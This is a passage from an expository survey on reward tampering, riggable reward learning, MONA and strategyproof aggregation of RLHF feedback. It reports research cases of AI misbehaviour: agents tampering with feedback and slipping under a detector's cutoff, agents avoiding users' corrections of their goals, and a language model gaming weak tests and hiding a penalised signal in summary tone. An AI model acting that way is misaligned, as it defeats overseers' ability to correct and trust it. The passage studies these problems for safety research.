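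The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward for every policy, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough, but constructing it may require strange reward functions. For the child with four equally likely combinations of answers, the construction uses 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward in the world where both parents say "banker", and half of each reward where the parents disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages these and gets the ordinary banker reward, as before. No designer wanted to penalize success as a doctor, so the theorem doesn't show that an unriggable process learns the right reward.

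A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is certain to lose reward. In the example of the child whose mother says "banker" and whose father says "doctor", if asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point under either reward function, then asking the father is better under both. The child still asks the mother, because this gives a score of 9 under the banker reward function, while asking the father gives a score of 1 under the doctor reward function.

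An agent that maximizes its expected reward under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. A riggable process might not cause one with its current reward functions, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that there is always a relabeling of those functions that would. A relabeling replaces each candidate with another reward function while preserving weighted averages. The theorem doesn't help in the chess example, where a loss for white is a win for black, so nothing can be worse under both reward functions.

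### Asking for directions in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid and trained agents on it 1,000 times for each set of possible answers. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker reward, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward, and every step costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent receives half of each reward.

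One experiment compared a standard agent, which learns its goal from whichever parent it asks first, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best plan | Its nominal reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
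| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same thing, equally likely to be either | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

*True reward treats the mother's answer as correct.*

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to ask a question whose answer it can already predict, because only an actual answer changes its reward function. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking, because an answer would leave it with a doctor's single point instead of half of the banker's 10 points.

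When any combination is possible, the agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong goal and gets −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. But the father's advice is wrong only because the experiment treats the mother as the authority. If the designers had chosen the father, the standard agent's plan would have been ideal. The result therefore shows that the agent picks its source by convenience, not that the father is a worse source.

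### The counterfactual repair

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general way to stop an agent from steering its learned reward function. The designer chooses a default policy, and the agent maximizes the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. This reward function is uninfluenceable because, in any given world, the result of following the default policy doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. The counterfactual oracles described earlier use a similar idea.

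Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate how an agent can steer a learned reward function. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward that people would have written if they had never switched it on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the note gives it no information about that reward.

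How well the repair works depends on the default policy. If the default in the gridworld were to ask nobody, the agent would be left with half of each reward in every world, and the agent would always take the money. The agent must also predict what would have happened under the default, which is hard if the default involves years of conversation with people.

### Correction while the agent is running

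Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it "will almost certainly be riggable". People base their corrections on what they see, and the agent affects what they see. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

This is a problem for ongoing human feedback, which is useful because designers can't foresee every mistake. If people can correct an agent's goal, an agent that plans ahead may gain by provoking some corrections and preventing others. The danger is greatest when training rewards an action for the higher ratings it leads to later. Freezing the learned reward during each round of training removes much of this incentive, but the next round's feedback still comes from people who have been using the system.

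People's preferences can also change, partly because of what the AI does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with reward functions that shift over time. The same action can then be good by a person's earlier standards and bad by their later ones, so even knowing exactly what someone wanted at the start would not determine which of their preferences the agent should serve. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for this setting and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

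### Reading incentives from a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to look for such incentives. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximizes, and circles everything else. Arrows show causes and the information available at each decision. The agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

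In the running example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favors rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function, and stepping on certain squares changes it directly. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The diagram explains this behavior with a path from the agent's actions through the future reward function to its future rewards.

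One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from later getting one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its behavior, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it neither seeks nor avoids the user's correction. In the example, it walks past the user and then collects diamonds.

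Another remedy is an uninfluenceable learning process, in which the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal. Such an agent will visit the user as soon as possible. Its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative, though this might include interrogating the user by force. The remedy also depends on the designer's assumptions about how feedback relates to the user's goal. If these are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may likewise ignore a correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy.

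Everitt and colleagues propose combining the remedies. The agent learns through an uninfluenceable process but plans as though people will never change that process. People can then replace the process at run time without giving the agent a reason to resist. This partly addresses the concession about run-time changes, but it requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise, the agent might, for example, want to change its reward function to persuade others that it will cooperate.

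### Approving actions the agent didn't take

When the evaluator is a program, developers can often deny the agent access to it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately lets a language model alter its own evaluator during training, but says that restricting permissions is generally simpler than the internal intervention it studies. Developers can't restrict access in the same way when the evaluator is a person the agent is supposed to help.

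*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to make it harder for an action to improve its own rating. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query, according to its likely long-term consequences. Training then adjusts only the query's probability.

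Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which deserves a rating of 1, or to tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives at that step. If the supervisor rates the action taken, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. With separate queries, the agent tampers half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating, so tampering adds 5 to both average ratings. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

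Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that changes the rating by an added amount that doesn't depend on the query. In the policy-gradient update, that amount multiplies a term that averages to zero, because the query is independent of the action taken. For a similar reason, a proper score stays proper when you add an amount that depends only on the outcome.

They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. An agent might persuade the supervisor that persuasion is good, which would raise the rating of persuasion alone. If tampering in the example adds 10 only when the queried action is also tampering, decoupling fails whenever the agent tampers more than 10% of the time. Below that rate, the average gain from tampering is less than 1, so working still scores higher. Decoupling could therefore keep rare tampering from becoming more common, but it might not remove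 tampering that is already frequent.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with it by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, penalized by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
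| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff.

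Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. An agent trained on approval considers only the rating of its next action, so it has no reason to look for the blocks, though it still moves them if it comes across them. The approval was also unusually good because it came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge the consequences of an action that nobody took.

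### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, develop the short-sighted part of this approach for language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to the immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it according to

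immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later doesn't count, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a future reward that the overseer didn't foresee. In the career example, the child would choose which parent to ask according to whether the overseer thinks it a sensible choice, and would get no credit for the easier goal that follows.

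Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the method gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, so the method doesn't make the learning process unriggable. Farquhar and colleagues leave such one-step tricks to other methods, and designers must keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

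The MONA experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

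In the other task, the model summarized a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions. The ordinarily trained model also hid nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the penalty wasn't what taught it to do so.

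The benefit depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of a frozen model's loan decision, the model being trained learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. Using a prediction market to forecast the reward could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on it. A proper score for the agent's forecast of an action's results couldn't serve as approval either, because computing it requires the outcome.

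This restriction also prevents an agent from learning an excellent plan whose value the overseer doesn't see, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also note that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model might still pursue a harmful plan for other reasons.

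### Learning the approval

MONA needs good approval for every step, and training a model to supply it may be the only practical way to get it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this approach in a gridworld from the original paper. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In data released with the original paper, agents with ordinary training did this in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

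Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of the intended behavior and the other the chance of the trick. The best version never used the trick but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might learn either the task or a way to exploit the classifiers.

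## Combining feedback from annotators who answer strategically

An agent can steer a learned reward function, and so can the people who give the feedback, by misreporting what they want.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If y's reward is 1 higher than z's, the annotator has a 73% chance of choosing y. If it is 5 higher, the chance is 99%.

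An annotator who cares about the final model has a reason to exaggerate, because the reward model combines their answers with everyone else's. Exaggerating is easy even when the only possible answers are "first" and "second". Someone with a mild preference for cautious responses might honestly choose them 73% of the time, but can appear to have a very strong preference by choosing them every time.

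### The mean and the median

Suppose three annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be, and their ideal values are 2, 5 and 9. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 5.33. If the third annotator reports 20 instead of 9, the mean rises to 9, which is that annotator's ideal value. Capping reports at 10 reduces the gain from exaggerating but doesn't remove it, since a report of 10 still moves the mean to 5.67.

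The median is 5, and it stays at 5 when the third annotator reports 20. That annotator could change it only by reporting a value below 5, which would lower it, away from their ideal. The first annotator could only raise it, also away from their ideal, and the second already has their ideal value. Nobody gains by lying, so the median is strategyproof. However, it ignores how far away the other values are, so it would still be 5 if the third annotator's true ideal were 90.

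### Why the median is an exception

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that if at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof voting rule that doesn't involve chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

The theorem does not apply to the median because the median needs to work only for single-peaked preferences. With such preferences, each person has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. The theorem assumes that a rule must also handle other rankings, such as 9 first, 2 second and 5 last.

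A developer could combine feedback on several features by taking the median of each one separately, but this is strategyproof only if people's preferences about one feature don't depend on the others. Suppose Alice wants long, technical answers, but if answers are short, she prefers plain ones, because short, technical answers skip steps. Bob wants short, plain answers, and Charlie wants short, technical ones. If all three are honest, the medians give short, technical answers. If Alice claims to want plain answers, she gets short, plain ones, which she prefers.

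The medians can also be impossible to satisfy together. If three annotators each want a news summary to be entirely about a different topic, the median share for every topic is zero, but the shares must add up to 100%.

### Preference learning as Borda count

RLHF combines annotators' answers according to a voting rule, even though it doesn't ask them for ideal values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, which in this setting is the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to another one.

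Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, changing the reward of any single response y can't improve the fit. This requires the predicted win rate of y to equal its actual win rate:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any reward. Real reward models generalize from limited data, so they rank responses by Borda count only approximately.

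Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose Alice ranks four responses A, B, C, D, and two other annotators rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone compares every pair honestly, B wins eight of its nine comparisons and A wins seven. If Alice pretends that B is the worst of the four, B wins only six and A still wins seven. A then has the highest reward, although two of the three annotators prefer B.

The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of annotators would vote against it. Siththaranjan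 and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

Developers can change the voting rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues point out that replacing the individual labels on each pair with the majority's choice, a common step in preparing data, turns Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model to do as well as possible against any rival model in a majority comparison. In a simple case this gives a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. Neither Copeland's rule nor the maximal lottery rule is strategyproof if annotators can have any ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that alignment already implements a voting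 rule, "often unintentionally", and that choosing a training loss amounts to designing a mechanism.

Some of this recent work tests voting rules against basic requirements, such as ranking one response above another when every annotator does. A reward model that can only add up fixed features may be unable to meet them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) measures how much leeway each response's score would need for such a model to meet them. These requirements cover only how a rule combines annotators' reports, so meeting them doesn't ensure that annotators report honestly.

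### What one dishonest annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harm misreporting can do and what the developer gives up by preventing it. In the paper's model, each of k annotators labels n fixed pairs of responses. Each response has known numerical features, and its value to an annotator is a weighted sum of them. A strategic annotator answers as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value to the annotators.

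Suppose response A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for humor, while B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for humor. Alice values only accuracy and Bob only humor, each with a weight of 1. If both answer honestly, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a method that maximizes the total chooses A. If Alice answers as though she disliked humor as much as she likes accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The lie raises Alice's true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Bob's from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the value to the worst-off group.

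They also prove that a single strategic annotator can destroy nearly all the value by claiming a strong preference about something nobody cares about. Suppose ten annotators value accuracy with a weight of 1, and an eleventh values only humor. Response A has one unit of accuracy. Response B has 0.01 units of humor and 1.01 units of elaborate formatting, which nobody values. If the eleventh annotator answers as though formatting had a weight of 10, B's apparent total is 10.1 against 10 for A, so B is chosen. The true total falls from 10 to 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh annotator.

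### What strategyproofness costs

Preventing such lies completely can be just as harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. Their proof turns an election into an RLHF problem by treating each candidate as a response with its own feature. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Under an extension of the theorem to methods that involve chance, the only strategyproof rules are lotteries over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed outcomes.

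To see where the factor of k comes from, suppose each of ten annotators has a different favorite response, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Deploying the second choice gives a total value of 9.9. A dictator, even one chosen at random, would deploy their own favorite, for a total of about 1. A rule limited to two fixed responses does no better when neither is the shared second choice.

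### The pessimistic median

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's labels alone.
2. Find the range of weights that is consistent with those labels, allowing for chance.
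3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within these ranges.
4. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the least favorable of these medians.

The main assumption is that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes a feature if its median weight is positive and minimizes it if the median is negative, so a majority vote between "more" and "less" settles each feature. If the developer knows the reported weights exactly, exaggerating a weight without changing its sign has no effect, and changing its sign can only help the annotators who want the opposite. In the formatting example, ten of the eleven annotators give formatting a weight of 0, so the median is 0 whatever the eleventh reports.

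This assumption fails whenever features compete, as detail and brevity do. It also fails in the examples with only two available responses, since a developer who must choose between A and B can't adjust accuracy and humor separately.

With limited data, the algorithm may get the sign of a small weight wrong, so an annotator can gain a little by exaggerating to make the sign clear. The possible gain is at most roughly proportional to

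κ · √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κ is larger if the labeled pairs say little about some of the policies that training might produce. Labeling four times as many pairs halves this limit. Exaggeration of this kind is mostly harmless, because it makes the annotator's true direction easier to detect.

The guarantee limits how far the policy's average value can fall short, and this limit has two parts. The first comes from using the median instead of the mean and is proportional to √(d/k). The second comes from estimation error and is proportional to k · √(d/n). With ten times as many annotators, each would have to label 100 times as many pairs to keep the second part from growing.

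The first part relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of annotators grows. This is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the mean weight is 1.2 and the median is −1, and recruiting more annotators won't reduce that gap, so the algorithm would leave out the grant information, as Borda count does. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so how well the method works on real feedback is unknown.

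### When ordinary training is strategyproof

Some RLHF systems give annotators no reason to lie. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that people's values are weighted sums of known features, but they treat deployment as a long series of choices between two responses. If the developer settles each choice by a separate vote, honesty is optimal as long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because each vote is between only two responses.

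One such rule answers each query as a randomly chosen annotator would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as this rule if the training queries resemble those in deployment. If annotators also answer consistently, RLHF is strategyproof.

This result is compatible with the Borda result because the two assume different uses of the reward model. Alice gained by ranking B last because this changed which response had the highest reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the chatbot chooses between two responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts, so a response that 60% of annotators prefer appears about 60% of the time. Alice then has no single winner to change. Her incentive to misreport returns if developers train the chatbot to produce the highest-reward response as often as possible.

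Copying a random annotator can still give poor results. If most people slightly prefer one response and a few strongly prefer the other, the few usually lose, and in the worst case the method achieves almost none of the possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found smaller losses on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But on the chatbot data, some of the 2,387 annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This was also true under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total welfare.

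### Paying for one's effect on others

A developer can instead charge people for influence. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to collective decisions, charges each participant for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

Suppose a company must train a shared chatbot to give either detailed or brief answers. Detailed answers are worth $50,000 to the legal department, while brief ones are worth $30,000 to sales and $10,000 to support. The company chooses detailed answers because their total value is higher, at $50,000 compared with $40,000. Without the legal department, it would have chosen brief answers, which are worth $40,000 to the other two departments, so legal pays $40,000 and the others pay nothing.

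If sales claimed that brief answers were worth $45,000 to it, brief answers would win. But legal would lose $50,000 and support would gain $10,000, so sales would pay the $40,000 difference for something worth $30,000 to it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply mechanism design to groups that share a language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The developer maximizes the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group that puts some value on every response, but values them unequally, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favorite response.

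In their mechanism, each group pays the difference between two amounts:

- the other groups' total value, minus the penalty, if the developer trained the model without this group
- the same quantity for the model trained with everyone

Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, and no honest group loses by taking part. If the reward models the developer uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

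Computing the payments exactly takes one additional training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can use models saved during the main training run, but a group's report affects those models, so the guarantee of honesty is no longer exact. Alternatively, the developer can stop the additional runs early. This keeps honesty optimal but can make some payments negative, in which case the developer has to pay the group.

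The mechanism was tested on Llama-2-7B with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones. Without payments, a group benefited from overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. With payments, honest reporting was best in every setting tested, consistent with the theorem.

The guarantee covers only groups that act alone. If sales and support both claim that brief answers are worth $60,000, brief answers win and neither department pays anything, because brief answers would have won on either claim alone.

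Payments like these could suit companies that commission a model together, but developers normally pay annotators and can hardly charge them. Peer prediction, described earlier, pays annotators for reports that help predict other people's reports, but an annotator with a large enough stake in the final model could still gain more by misreporting.

### Annotators who know different things

A median protects against exaggeration but not against mistakes that most annotators share. If two of three annotators wrongly believe that a drug dose is safe, the median is wrong even if everyone is honest. Giving more weight to better-informed annotators would help, but the developer would have to know who they are.

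*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting each worker's weight over time, so that honest workers gain more long-term influence or payment than dishonest ones. Weighting people by accuracy makes sense for questions of fact, but on questions of value it would favor those who agree with the standard used to measure accuracy.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differences in values and knowledge as hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model. Their reward model predicts a range of values for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some labels favored helpful responses and others favored harmless ones. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in predicted values for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the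 harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the labels were mixed.

Judging responses by the bottom of their range also made the reward model safer. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, it rated the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The range shows that annotators disagree, but not whether the disagreement comes from their preferences or their knowledge.

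Annotators' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the model. In an experiment reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), one short video about what an agent could do significantly changed which behavior people preferred. The paper recommends showing annotators how the agent really behaves before asking for their preferences, and warns that a developer could manipulate them with a misleading selection of clips.

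Some annotators may have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful. The inconsistency was also systematic, so it would not average out. This makes strategic answers harder to detect, since a bias in someone's labels may come from confusion rather than strategy.

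### Evidence of strategic behavior

The case that annotators answer strategically is mostly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct examples, Sun and colleagues simulate dishonest answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their datasets as honest. None of them measures how often annotators misreport.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a randomized trial described in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personalized recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the data would help to learn people's tastes in music. People who expected recommendations used the player differently from the others, which suggests that they were trying to influence their recommendations. In a survey, many participants admitted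 to "gaming" their recommendation algorithms, though a sizable share said they didn't.

Those listeners had more reason to be strategic than most annotators do. Their choices determined their own recommendations, whereas a paid annotator is one of many and may never use the finished chatbot. Companies that share a model with competitors, and activists who volunteer to rate political answers, have a stronger incentive than paid annotators. A similar trial could measure the effect of this incentive by telling half of a group of annotators that they will later use the model they are helping to train.

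## Whether training finds the behavior the reward makes optimal

The theorems behind these designs prove that honesty has the highest expected reward, but not that a model trained on that reward will become honest. Training changes a model in small steps, based on the outputs the model samples, so the model can stop short of the best behavior or learn a behavior that resembles it only during training.

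For a stated confidence in a fixed answer, training can reach the honest value fairly easily through small steps. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score changes with q at the rate (p − q) · G″(q), where G is the convex curve of an honest forecaster's expected score. For the Brier and log scores, this rate is positive when q is too low and negative when q is too high, so every small step toward p raises the expected score, and there is no other local maximum where training could get stuck. This may be why models trained with these scores usually became well calibrated on the kinds of question used in training.

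Training has more difficulty finding the optimal behavior when a model must change two things at once. Under Brier-2, which rewards correctness minus twice the Brier penalty, a model with a 0.4 chance of answering correctly averages −0.08 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. But changing only the answer lowers the reward to −0.32, and changing only the confidence lowers the average to −0.40. Training can find the better combination only if the model sometimes samples both changes together.

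Some behaviors are also too rare for training to find. If a model produces a certain kind of output once in a million attempts and training samples 100,000 outputs, there is about a 90% chance that the output never appears, however large its reward would be.

### Bidders that don't learn to bid honestly

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, prove what happens when bidders learn from experience instead of working out the best bid. In their model, two people each tell a software agent what an item is worth to them, and the agents bid for them in a long series of second-price auctions. The agents use multiplicative weights, an algorithm that favors bids that would have done well so far. It is no-regret, meaning that in the long run each agent does about as well as the best single bid would have done.

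If the item is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other, the first user would win and pay 0.5 if both agents bid honestly. In simulations, the first user's agent wins almost every auction but pays only about 0.27 on average. Once that agent always bids above 0.5, the second agent earns nothing with any bid up to 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer an honest bid to a lower one. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the second agent's bids stay spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5.

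Users can therefore gain by lying to their own agents, even though the auction is strategyproof for people who bid directly. Someone who values the item at 0.4 and tells their agent so will always lose to a rival who values it at 0.5. If they claim a value of 1 instead, their agent will always win, at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction.

First-price auctions give the opposite result. If two such agents' bids settle into a stable pattern, the agent with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value. Honest bidding in a second-price auction would produce the same outcome, so users have no reason to mislead their agents.

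With more exploration, agents can learn to bid honestly in a second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their results with earlier work in which every agent first bids at random for a long time and then learns to bid honestly. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes a low-value bidder that gets no signal about its bids, so it bids at random. Occasionally giving that bidder the item would provide a signal, but doing so costs the seller money, and the less often the seller does it, the longer the bidder takes to learn.

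### Sellers that exploit a learning buyer

A seller who knows how a buyer learns can earn much more than the usual theory allows. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider one seller and one buyer, whose value for the item is drawn anew each round. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, which rarely chooses a bid whose average past reward is well below that of the best bid. Many standard no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based.

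Suppose there are 1,200 rounds, and the item is worth $0.25 to the buyer half the time, $0.50 a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller $300. In Braverman and colleagues' example, the seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds to anyone who bids $1, then charges $1 for it:

- When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding, because the price never exceeds its value.
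- When it is worth $0.50, the buyer also keeps bidding, because the early profits outweigh the later losses until the last round.
- When it is worth $0.25, the early profits run out at round 800 and the buyer stops.

The seller earns $400. With a more elaborate price schedule, the seller can take nearly the full $600 that the items are worth to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several buyers.

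The buyer is easy to exploit even though it has no regret in the formal sense, because no single bid for each value would have done better. When the item is worth $0.50, the buyer would have done better by stopping at round 800, as it does when the item is worth $0.25. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also avoids this kind of regret, and prove that no seller can earn noticeably more from a buyer using it than by charging the best fixed price.

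### Models that can't fit every question

Equally proper rules can lead to different models if a model can't get everything right. Suppose two kinds of event are equally common and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. A small model can learn either of two compromises:

| Model's forecasts | Brier score lost | Log score lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| 0.65 and 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.024 |

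*Average loss compared with perfect forecasts of 0.50 and 0.99.*

The Brier score favors the first compromise and the log score favors the second, so the designer's choice of rule determines which errors remain. Tan and colleagues suggest that their rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence could be useful when a model has limited capacity or optimization is difficult.

### Telling a model the rule

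A capable model might follow the theory without training if told the rule. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, told language models the rules of a second-price auction with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They also tried an ascending auction, in which the price rises and each bidder only decides when to leave. It has the same winner and price as the second-price auction.

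| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

*Average difference between the bid and the item's value to the bidder.*

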